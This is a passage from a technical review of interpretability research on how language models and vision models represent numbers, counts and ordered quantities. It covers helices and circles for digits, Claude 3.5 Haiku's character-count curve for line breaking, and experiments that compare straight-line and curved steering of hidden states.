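Circles avoid the precision problem because each one has to separate only a few values. A period of 10 puts neighbouring last digits 36° apart, so a small error does not change the digit. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by exactly 10, which is what a correct last digit and an error in the tens would produce.

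Levy and Geva's circles differ slightly from this helix. On their circle for the tens digit, the numbers 40 to 49 share one position and 50 jumps to the next, whereas on the helix's circle with period 100, each number is 3.6° past the one before. A probe could read the tens digit from either circle, so the accuracy of Levy and Geva's probes does not show which of the two a model has.

### Waves in other models

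Similar waves appear in many models' input embeddings, the fixed vectors that tokens have before the first layer. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the numbers 0 to 999 from these vectors in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. A probe built from sines and cosines was almost always right on held-out numbers, while probes linear in the number or its logarithm did much worse. Kadlčík and colleagues take this to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but their score counts a reading of 501 for 500 as a complete failure, so an accurate magnitude axis would also fail the test.

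OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings showed little sign of waves, and the wave probe did poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore does not require waves in the input embeddings, although this model might form them in later layers.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, a follow-up by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), examined hidden states and ordinary sentences about times, quantities and measurements. Wave probes identified held-out numbers with more than 80% accuracy in most layers of six models and were least accurate in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. The models' input embeddings had the same 63 strongest frequencies.

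Karkada and colleagues' theory of word co-occurrence also predicts waves, but it does not single out a period of 10. To produce that period, numbers that share a last digit would have to appear together more often than expected from the distance between them.

Models may well represent numbers with both a compressed axis for rough size and a set of waves for exact digits. Regressions on the logarithm barely detect the waves, and tests of exact recovery barely detect the axis, which explains much of the disagreement. If so, neither "linear" nor "circular" describes the whole representation.

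### When a number is several tokens

The earlier derivations from softmax assumed that each number has its own token. Llama 3 has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, but Llama 2 and Mistral split numbers into single digits, so their output log-odds compare digits.

To see what this changes, take the Gaussian with centre z and fixed spread s, and suppose the model has already written the digits T and only the units digit remains. The candidates are 10T + a and 10T + b, and the log-odds of b against a are

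(b − a)·(z − 10T − (a + b)/2) / s².

The log-odds depend on z only through the remainder z − 10T. The remainder is 3 whether the model is about to finish writing 43, 143 or 1,043, so the log-odds are the same in each case. The component of the context vector that determines them therefore does not need to represent the size of the number.

The log-odds between first digits also cannot define a direction for magnitude across numbers of different lengths. A "1" can begin 1, 15 or 150, so as the quantity rises from 90 to 110, the most likely first digit changes from 9 to 1. If a model that writes numbers one digit at a time has a magnitude axis, the axis must come from something other than the log-odds between number tokens.

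Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Mistral do have a linear direction for a number's value. Llama 3 represents individual digits on circles, even though it reads and writes up to three digits as one token. Levy and Geva's probes were about equally accurate for Llama 3 and Mistral. So how a model splits numbers into tokens determines what its log-odds compare, but it doesn't seem to determine how the middle layers represent numbers.

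A model can represent a quantity before it writes the digits. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), a probe on the hidden state predicted the order of magnitude of the coming number with more than 90% accuracy. The log-odds of the next digit don't contain this information, because they would be the same whether the model was certain of 15 or certain of 150.

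When a model reads a number digit by digit, its hidden states encode the value of the digits so far. In the number 12345678, Zhu and colleagues could decode approximately 12 from the hidden state of the "2" and 123 from that of the "3". But Mistral does not seem to use these running values to add. In the problem 5678 + 1234, the researchers replaced the hidden state of the "6" with one from the same position in 9999. The model answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, so the replacement had changed only that digit. If the model used the running value, it should have treated the first number as beginning with 99.

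Both codes work less well for longer numbers. Zhu and colleagues' readings became less precise for numbers with more digits. Štefánik and colleagues studied a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whose tokens hold up to three digits each. They could recover the preceding token of a long number from the last token's hidden state with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

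### Outside the training interval

In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), Wallace, Wang and colleagues ran an early extrapolation test on older language models and word vectors. They trained a probe on 80% of the whole numbers from −500 to 500 and applied it to numbers from −2,000 to 2,000. It accurately decoded held-out numbers inside the training range but failed on numbers outside it. A question-answering model also did worse on larger numbers. When the researchers multiplied the numbers in its texts by factors from 11 to 100, its score on questions about the largest or smallest item fell from 67.7 to 32.0 out of 100.

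Such a failure does not prove that the code stops at 500. If a model stores exactly log x, a linear probe for x fitted on the numbers from 50 to 100 has an R² of 0.992 on those numbers, but it predicts 148 for 200, 265 for 1,000 and −70 for 10. The hidden states continue along the same straight line outside the fitted range, but the probe is accurate only within it. A probe for log x would extrapolate perfectly, so a fairer test of the logarithmic code would be to fit one to numbers of two to five digits and apply it to numbers of eight to ten digits.

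The helix's periods (2, 5, 10 and 100) all divide 100, so 30 and 130 fall on the same point on every circle, and only the linear term distinguishes them. In GPT-J, the first principal component jumps at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different space. We should not expect a helix fitted to two-digit numbers to work for larger ones, at least in this model.

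Most recent number probes have not been tested this way. Kadlčík and colleagues, Levy and Geva, and Štefánik and colleagues held out random numbers from inside the training range, which tests interpolation. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an exception in models that also process images. Their visual encoding of a count stays linear at magnitudes where the models can no longer name the number.

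Probes can also fail when only the format of the numbers changes, not their range. Yuchi and colleagues' probe for ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. Training on both formats brought R² back above 0.998, so a shared direction exists, but training on one format may not recover it. Štefánik and colleagues found a similar effect of context, in which probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences, while those trained on ordinary sentences worked on both.

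## Counts

Unlike the value of a numeral, a count isn't written in the text, so the model has to compute it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, counts the characters in a line to determine where to break it. This case is useful for the log-odds account because the model uses the count to choose between two options, a newline and the next word.

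In one prompt, no line is longer than 50 characters. The last line has 42 so far and ends with "also called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line, whereas "tin" would have fitted. The model has to work out these lengths, because tokens reach it as arbitrary integers and only the earlier line breaks indicate the width.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku gave newlines a high probability in the right places. The table lists three of the quantities Haiku represents when predicting these line breaks. For each quantity, it gives the share of variance among the vectors for different values that a few principal components capture.

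| Quantity | Where | Components | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a token, 1 to 14 characters | Input embeddings | 3 | 70% |
| Characters in the line so far, 1 to 150 | Layer 2 | 6 | 95% |
| Characters remaining, under 40 | Output of the heads that compare count and width | 2 | 92% |

### From token lengths to a character count

Each attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it can look back to. The larger the inner product of query and key, the more that token contributes to what the head adds to the current hidden state.

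In the first layer, five heads do most of the counting. Each attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads make this switch after different numbers of tokens. One switches after about four tokens. Since a token has about four characters on average, its output at first indicates a count of about 16 characters. Once its attention has left the newline, its output indicates a larger count. Each head also corrects for recent tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

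The output of each of these heads varies almost entirely along one direction, but the directions differ, so the sum of the outputs traces a curve. Heads in the second layer refine it. Estimates from the five first-layer heads have an R² of 0.93, and estimates from 11 heads across both layers reach 0.97. According to the 2026 archival version of the paper, attention affects the count four times as much as the feedforward steps do.

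### Ten features on a rippled curve

A linear probe predicts the count from these early hidden states with an R² of 0.985. Counts arranged on a half circle would give almost exactly the same R², and Gurnee and colleagues warn that this result does not show that the counts lie along a line.

They also trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and found ten features that encode the count piecewise, each responding to one range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active at once. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the code is coarser for long lines.

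The average hidden states for the 150 counts also form a curve, which twists through six dimensions and looks like a helix in the first three. Hidden states rebuilt from only the ten features follow this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

Dictionaries of different sizes found features that cover very similar stretches of the curve, though some features split according to line width. The pieces are therefore not just an artefact of dictionary size, as they would be if a larger dictionary simply cut the curve more finely.

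The curve also has ripples, meaning that it bends back and forth more than a plain arc would. A simple example shows why this helps to tell neighbouring counts apart. Place 150 counts evenly around a circle, so that neighbours are 2.4° apart. Then add two more circles in four new dimensions, on which the same counts go round two and three times, and shrink everything so that each vector keeps its original length. The squared distance between neighbours grows by a factor of about

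(1² + 2² + 3²) / 3 = 14/3,

so the distance itself grows by a factor of 2.2. With the same amount of noise, a model would confuse neighbours much less often.

The cost is some interference between distant counts. For two counts that are an angle δ apart on the first circle, the cosine similarity is

(cos δ + cos 2δ + cos 3δ) / 3.

It falls to zero at 45°, compared with 90° on a single circle. It then turns negative, and is slightly positive again between 120° and 135°. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rebound, which they call ringing, in the average hidden states, the features and the probe weights.

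A rippled curve in six dimensions is a compromise between giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction and placing them all on a straight line. Perpendicular directions would avoid interference, but the model would need 150 dimensions. A line would need only one, but to keep the counts well apart on it, the longest vectors would have to be far longer than the shortest, and the normalisation before each step would remove much of that difference.

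This fits the theory of Karkada and colleagues, which predicts that the components are waves. Sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most possible for that number. An exact match is unlikely because the widening stretches break the translation symmetry that the theory assumes.

Two experiments show that Haiku uses this subspace. Deleting it from one early layer greatly worsened predictions where the next token was a newline and barely affected other tokens. In the "aluminum" prompt, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average state for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Making this swap in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

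### Rotating the curve to find the end of the line

The model stores the width of earlier lines at the newline tokens, on a second curve. To compute how close the current line is to its end, it has to compare that width with a count stored at another token.

Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, do this by rotating one curve relative to the other. On a plain circle, let the query for count c have the angle θ(c) + φ and the key for width w the angle θ(w). Their inner product is

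cos(θ(w) − θ(c) − φ),

which peaks when the width exceeds the count by the fixed amount that corresponds to φ. The head then attends strongly to the newline. Because only the difference matters, the same rotation works for every line width.

Before a boundary head rotates them, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and each count is most similar to the width of equal value. After the rotation, the similarity reaches almost 1, and each count is most similar to a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

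Gurnee and colleagues argue that one-dimensional codes would make this comparison impossible, because the inner product would be a multiple of c·w, which does not peak where c and w are close. This argument applies only to comparisons made by the attention score. A head could instead copy a straight-line code for the width to the current token, where w − c would be a linear function of the two codes. The need to distinguish neighbouring counts is therefore the stronger reason for a curve.

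One boundary head is not enough, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses about three boundary heads per layer, with different offsets. One head's output varies most between 0 and 10 remaining characters and again between 15 and 20, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Their summed outputs form a curve in a plane, with evenly spaced values. Again, deleting this plane mainly affected newline prediction.

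The attention mechanism also implies a way to mislead the model. In lists of code changes, "@@" marks positions, and a line's count may need to start somewhere other than the newline. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, heads that normally attend to the previous newline attended partly to "@@", and the model failed to predict the newline. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly code symbols and separators, which often drew the heads' attention too.

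### A linear decision from a curved count

About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. Gurnee and colleagues took the average vector for each value of both quantities, from 1 to 15 characters, and added every characters-remaining vector to every word-length vector. A flat boundary separates the sums where the word fits from those where it does not.

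On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, which is the probability that it ranks a random position before a newline above a random position before another token. Some errors are unavoidable because the model may predict a different next word from the one in the text.

The log-odds account describes this last step well. The log-odds of a newline against "aluminum" are linear in the context vector, even though the two tokens are not a counterfactual pair, so a direction that separates "fits" from "does not fit" can contribute directly to these log-odds. However, a flat boundary between the two cases does not show that the log-odds change by an equal amount for each extra character.

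The log-odds account doesn't determine the shape of the count's representation, because no output token means "42 characters so far". A line with 42 characters and a width of 50 has the same room left as one with 92 characters and a width of 100, so both should give the same log-odds if everything else is equal. The output therefore constrains the difference between width and count, which the model can compute from a straight, curved or piecewise code. In Haiku, the count's representation is curved and piecewise, although the choice that depends on it has a linear boundary.

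### The same curve in open models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) repeated the analysis on open-weight models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Accuracy is the share of expected line breaks that the model predicted.

| Model | Accuracy | Best probe R² | Layer | Variance in 3 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 | 93.9% |
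| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 0.36 | 6 | 78.8% |

The stronger models have smooth curves. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, features peak at positions across the whole line. Pythia 410M did far better than the largest GPT-2, a model several times its size, so Sinii and Balagansky suggest that exposure to formatted text matters more than scale.

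Compared with Anthropic's results, the probes are less accurate, the count is clearest in later layers, and three components rather than six capture nearly all the variance. In the best models, the first two components complete one cycle about every 155 characters, which Sinii and Balagansky note is close to the line width. But with a single line width, characters so far and characters remaining always add up to about 150, so the analysis cannot distinguish a curve for one from a curve for the other. The period may also reflect the range of counts they tested, since in Karkada and colleagues' theory the ends of an open range set the frequencies.

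In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 96.8% of the variance in three components. Deleting those components sharply increased the error in line breaks, while deleting three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained the model to move its hidden states towards a perfect helix, without any training on its outputs. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks.

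However, copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The training must also have changed something outside those three dimensions, so the improvement is not evidence that the helix alone determines where the model breaks a line.

Rotated curves also appear in a different task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 respond more strongly as the end approaches, each over a different part of the sentence. The same heads also track the length of repeated strings, such as DNA sequences, when the prompt never states it. The heads' keys for the target length and queries for the current position lie on two curves, aligned so that keys and queries match best when the position equals the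 target.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari studied when such a curve forms in a small transformer trained on synthetic text with a fixed line width. The curve emerged fairly suddenly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Deleting the count subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve took shape. This supports the view that the curve is part of how the model solves the task and not a by-product of reading text. But because the line width was fixed, the model never had to compare a count with a varying limit, so the need for rotation cannot explain the curve here.

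### Brackets, indentation and tables

Results are less uniform for other ordered quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested five of them in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. The table gives the range of results over the three models. Scores are accuracies on held-out data, except for magnitude (the power of ten of a number in the text), where the probe is a regression.

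| Quantity | Values | Best probe score | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–100% | 1 |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% | 1 |
| Indentation of code | 0–5 | 94–95% | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% | 1–4 |
| Magnitude | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that clean one-dimensional curves appear only when the model can compute the quantity from the token itself, as they believe it can for columns and bracket depth. Quantities that require information from other positions need more dimensions. Magnitude forms no orderly curve, and in the Gemma models, none of the leading features for it rose or fell steadily as magnitude increased.

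The evidence for this rule is weak, especially for brackets. A closing bracket is the same token at every depth, so the token alone cannot determine the depth. The bracket probes scored at least 99% on their training data but little more than half that on new data. In Gemma 2 2B, the average states for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, while the average state for depth 0 is far from them. One outlier is enough to put most of the variance in one component, so that component may encode whether a token is inside or outside brackets rather than a count.

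The paper presents its one-component results as a replication of the curve in Haiku, but the two results are quite different. Six components are needed to explain 95% of the variance for Haiku's character count. A quantity with more than 90% of its variance in one component is closer to a straight line, though its values may be unevenly spaced along it. Gurnee and colleagues also found curves with ringing for table rows and columns in Haiku, like those for characters.

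The models also differ in how they process the same quantity. Some heads in Qwen3 4B greatly change the distances between indentation levels but keep the levels in order, as Haiku's heads do with character counts. The Gemma models change the distances much less, although the probes are equally accurate. When Bassi and Tomar replaced the top three components for one indentation level with those of another, probe accuracy fell by 49 to 67 percentage points, while doing the same with random directions made no difference. This locates the information but does not show whether the model's predictions depend on it.

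### A direction from two to three

The binary theory would treat a count as a series of contrasts such as 2⇒3, each with one direction across all contexts. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tests this in 46 vision models, using pictures of handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered objects such as spheres. Within each type of picture, the study paired similar images of two and three and checked whether the differences between the paired images' vectors pointed the same way.

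They did so more often than chance in every model and every type of picture. But the direction from one type carried over to another in only 46.9% of tests, while dog⇒horse carried over in 99.3% and young⇒old in 94.6%, perhaps because their visual cues stay the same across types of picture.

The results depend on the model. In a model trained only to classify images, 8 of the 12 transfers between types were no better than chance. In a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, all 12 were better than chance. Even in CLIP, the average cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29 between types, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a type. Captions may help because the word "three" can accompany very different pictures.

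Sonthalia and colleagues tested only this step, so their results do not show whether 3⇒4 has the same direction and length, as a straight-line code would require.

### Where exact counting breaks down

Language models count short lists well. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion.

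Dai and Fan (2026) tested longer lists in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asking 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. They defined a model's counting capacity as the longest list it counts correctly more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Letting models reason before answering did not change the median, possibly because identical items give them nothing to attach a running total to. Capacity also depended heavily on the separator. For example, one model's capacity fell from 89 to 19 when a section sign replaced the comma.

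Accuracy typically falls from above 80% to below 20% as the list grows by only a tenth of the capacity. A representation that gradually became less precise would lose accuracy more slowly. If errors were normally distributed, a rounded count would be exactly right 80% of the time at a standard deviation of 0.39 and 20% of the time at 1.97. If the standard deviation grew in proportion to the count, the list would have to become five times as long for accuracy to fall that far. The widening stretches in Haiku's character count are therefore not enough to explain the collapse.

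Dai and Fan also applied a linear probe to the final prompt token in six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The probe could read the count in every layer they tested, most accurately in early layers. Beyond each model's capacity, the estimate from early layers kept rising in five of the six models, but only 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as before. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose. The count can therefore be read linearly only over a limited range.

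Even within the range, this readout does not determine the answer. Changing the final token's hidden state along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. Copying the whole final-layer state from another prompt did change it, even when Dai and Fan set the probe's coordinate back to its old value. The probe therefore seems to read a part of the vector that does not affect the odds between number tokens, which the softmax derivation allows. The direction does seem to matter earlier in the computation, because shifting the hidden states along it at all the item positions in middle layers changed the answer in three of the models.

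*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes failures in counting repeated tokens to how information travels through the model, not to a missing representation of the count.

Models that process images have similar limits. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), they mostly undercounted when the number of objects exceeded their range. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, exact accuracy ranged from 11% for Qwen3-VL 8B to 52% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and even the strongest models were right about 20% of the time for 61 to 80 objects. An estimate that rises too slowly at high counts would produce undercounts, but the study measured answers, not hidden states. The model in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* could use counts that it could not name to judge whether an image and a list of characters contained the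 same number of items.

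## What interventions show about lines and curves

A probe can succeed by reading information that does not determine the model's answer, as in Dai and Fan's study of counting. To find out whether a model uses a line or a curve, researchers have to move its hidden states along each and compare the outputs. The experiments with time neurons and line breaks showed that certain directions and subspaces affect the model's output, but they did not compare paths of different shapes.

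### A direction for birth years

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested whether adding a single vector can change a number that a model recalls. They asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" for six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they took 1,000 well-known people or places and used partial least squares to find the directions that best track the model's own answers, correct or not.

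Seven directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. The R² was only 0.43 for elevation and at least 0.79 for the other properties. Across the models tested, two or three directions usually gave 80% of the best R², and two to six gave 95%.

They then added multiples of one direction to the hidden states around the name, in five layers centred about 30% of the way through the model. They did this for 100 new people or places per property, at 80 strengths that covered the range in the training data. The rank correlation between strength and answer was 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation had by far the worst regression fit but one of the strongest steering effects, so R² is a poor guide to the effect of an intervention.

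For Karl Popper, born in 1902, the best of the top six directions had a rank correlation of 0.98:

| Strength | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1880 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1964 | 1968 | 2012 |

The answers always move in the expected direction, but in very uneven steps. The full vector adds 110 years in one direction and removes only 22 in the other. For the population of the German town Zittau, the first small step takes the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and larger steps take it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that the representation is monotonic along this direction but not linear. They suggest that frequent numbers in the training data and how the model splits numbers into tokens may cause the jumps. The answer also shows only the most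 probable text, so it can jump even if the log-odds change smoothly.

A monotone effect is therefore evidence for the ordering claim and for the model's use of that order, but not for a straight-line code. In the half-circle example, suppose later layers read the year from the angle of the hidden state. Starting at 1950, adding one, two or three units of the vector that points towards later years gives 1975, 1985 and 1990. The rank correlation between the units added and the year is perfect even though the code is an arc. Starting at 1900, adding the same vector has no effect until the state passes the centre of the circle, when the year read jumps to 2000.

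The directions were also not very specific. Steering along the birth-year direction changed answers about death years with a rank correlation of 0.68, though some effect is reasonable because lifespans are limited. In a wider comparison of properties, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for others in Llama 2 7B, and 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13B model. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a general scale from small to large, which it converts into years or metres depending on the question.

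### A curve of predicted distributions

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a task very close to the softmax derivations for number tokens. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a Gaussian and examined its predictions for the next number. The model has one token for each number from 0 to 999. After about 100 numbers, its predicted distribution closely matched the Gaussian that produced the list.

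In plots of the leading principal components, hidden states for means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the spread fixed at 100, formed a smooth, strongly bent curve. States for a mean of 500 and spreads from 20 to 200 formed a second curve, perpendicular to the first. Other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families had similar curves.

A nine-way linear probe identified the mean with 0.87 accuracy in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. Its weight vectors changed gradually from one mean to the next. A separate probe, trained to tell 300 from 350, did progressively worse on pairs further up the range. Sarfati and colleagues take this local transfer as a sign of curvature.

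However, a straight line could produce both probe results. A probe that separates 300 from 350 has its threshold near 325, so it would place both 350 and 400 on the high side and score 50% on that pair, unless researchers reset the threshold. A straight line could also explain the gradual change in weight vectors. If the hidden states lay on a straight line with Gaussian noise, the weight vectors of the best nine-way probe would lie on a parabola, for the same reason that number tokens do when the context vectors are straight. A better test would be whether the 300-versus-350 direction still ranks 700 above 650.

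The steering experiment is more informative. Sarfati and colleagues separately averaged the last-layer states for means of 300 and 700, then added half the difference between these averages to states for 300. The output's mean moved to about 500, but its spread rose well above 100. When they instead moved the states along a smooth curve fitted through the averages for all nine means, the spread stayed close to 100.

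Steering with probe weights gave a similar contrast. Adding the difference between the weight vectors for 700 and 300 again increased the spread of the output. Steering along a direction that changed gradually, following the probes for intermediate means, kept the spread nearly constant between 300 and 500 but not over the whole range.

### Why the halfway output is too wide

This result seems to contradict the softmax derivation, in which the primal midpoint of two Gaussians, each with a spread of 100, also has a spread of 100. One difference is that the derivation averages context vectors, whereas Sarfati and colleagues took their step just before the final normalisation.

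But the normalisation would make the output narrower. In Llama models, it divides the hidden state by its overall size and then multiplies each entry by a fixed number. If h₁ and h₂ are the two average states, the context vector for their midpoint is

λ = a·λ₁ + b·λ₂, with a + b = (‖h₁‖ + ‖h₂‖) / ‖h₁ + h₂‖ ≥ 1.

The sum a + b is at least 1 because a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. If both outputs are Gaussians with spread s, the midpoint's output is a Gaussian with spread s/√(a + b), which is at most s.

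The more likely explanation is that the model's outputs aren't exactly Gaussian. The primal midpoint depends on the product of the two original probabilities, so it is very sensitive to small probabilities far from the centre. If each output had a small uniform background, like the mixture in the softmax derivations, the midpoint would have a spread of about 145 with a background of 0.1% and about 195 with 1%. Each original distribution would still have a spread of at most 106, so the background would be almost invisible in a plot of the outputs.

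A background probability also bends the straight line that exact Gaussians would produce, which would account for the curve. Researchers could test this without steering by averaging the log-probabilities that the model gives each number in the two contexts. If the averaged distribution were about as wide as the steered one, the tails would be enough to explain the result.

Softmax also predicts why another of the study's methods worked poorly. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the hidden state for any combination of mean and spread by adding a shift along the first curve to a shift along the second, and the predictions were poor. For an exact Gaussian with mean z and spread s, the context vector is (z/s², 1/s²), so its first entry depends on both the mean and the spread. Suppose the mean starts at 500 and the spread at 100. One shift raises the mean to 700, and another narrows the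 spread to 50. Adding both shifts to the starting vector gives (0.22, 0.0004), which is the vector for a Gaussian centred at 550. The correct vector for a mean of 700 and a spread of 50 is (0.28, 0.0004).

The model can also produce wide distributions without steering when the evidence changes. In another experiment, the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean quickly moved to 700, but its spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. Whether straight steering is a failure depends on whether the researcher wanted confidence in 500 or uncertainty between 300 and 700.

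### Letters and ages

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares straight and curved steering on four simple addition tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the tasks use ordered values that don't cycle. One asks which letter comes one or two places after a given letter. The other states Alice's age and how much older Bob is, and asks for Bob's age, which ranges from 10 to 100. The remaining two tasks use weekdays and months.

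They averaged the hidden states at layer 28 over all prompts with the same answer and fitted a spline (a smooth curve) through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output distributions for the same answers. If the two curves match, the distance between two ages along the first curve should be proportional to the distance between them along the second.

| Task | Correlation using distance along the activation curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
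|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The correlations of 0.999 show that the steps have fairly even lengths in both spaces, but not that the two curves have the same shape. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the correct order when they fitted the curves. If 91 points are all equally far apart and a path visits them in order of age, the distance along the path is nearly proportional to the difference in age, wherever the points are. Two unrelated sets of such points would therefore give paths whose distances match almost perfectly, even though the straight-line distances would carry no information. The results for weekdays and months are better evidence of order, because the researchers read the position of each value from the hidden states.

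The steering results do not depend on these correlations. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the hidden state in 50 steps from its average for one answer to its average for another, either along the curve or along a straight line. The most likely answer passed through the values in between on the curve, but probability jumped from one value to a distant one on the straight line. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any letter or age.

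For letters, the outputs' total deviation from the curve of normal output distributions was 2.42 along the activation curve and 6.95 along the straight line. For ages, the totals were 5.21 and 13.49, respectively.

Softmax predicts this kind of jump when the model is nearly certain of each answer. Suppose one context gives "36" a probability of 0.9 and "91" a probability of one in a million, the other context does the reverse, and both give "60" one in a million. At the midpoint of the two context vectors, "36" and "91" are each about 950 times as likely as "60", so the most likely age switches directly from 36 to 91. An unrelated word with a probability of 0.002 in both contexts would be about twice as likely as either age there. This calculation is exact only for context vectors, and a few nonlinear layers follow layer 28, but it matches both observed problems. If the distributions over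 ages were exactly Gaussian, the straight path would have passed through 60.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path through the normal output distributions and searched for hidden states that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The search did not use the activation curve, but the path it found moved towards that curve. For letters, the curve accounted for this path with an R² of 0.78, compared with 0.23 for a straight line. For ages, the longest numerical range, the match was only partial, with figures of 0.47 and 0.24.

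In a further experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, researchers grouped weekday problems by the size of the number to add. The model was less certain when the number was larger. Each group formed its own circle, and the circles were stacked roughly like a cylinder. Steering around a circle changed the day but kept that group's level of uncertainty. Certainty therefore seems to have its own dimension here, as it does in the Gaussian example.

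### Temperatures, ages and years

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined similar quantities in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". They describe the shape as a line for temperature and age, and as a helix for years. "Line" may only mean that the values form an open range instead of a cycle.

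If ages do lie close to a straight line in layer 19, this need not conflict with the strongly bent curve in layer 28. The sentences in the first study only mention an age, whereas in the second study the model is about to output one. Softmax requires a bent path at the output when predictions are narrow and have flat tails, but not in a middle layer that only stores an age.

To steer the model, Bhalla and colleagues divided each range into 5 to 10 intervals, averaged the hidden states in each, and moved a hidden state in a straight line from one average to the next. For temperature, they added ", which is" to the end of the sentence and tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" and "cold" to "hot" and "burning". These changed smoothly and in the expected order. They describe no comparison with a single straight path, so the experiment shows that the model uses these representations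 but not that it needs their curvature.

The study mainly examines how sparse autoencoders represent such shapes. Five types of autoencoder used many more features than the number of dimensions the curve occupied, and individual features covered overlapping stretches of it. A few features, active at every value, could together have spanned the whole curve. When the values were years, most autoencoders had some features for the decade and others that were active every ten years, on years with the same last digit.

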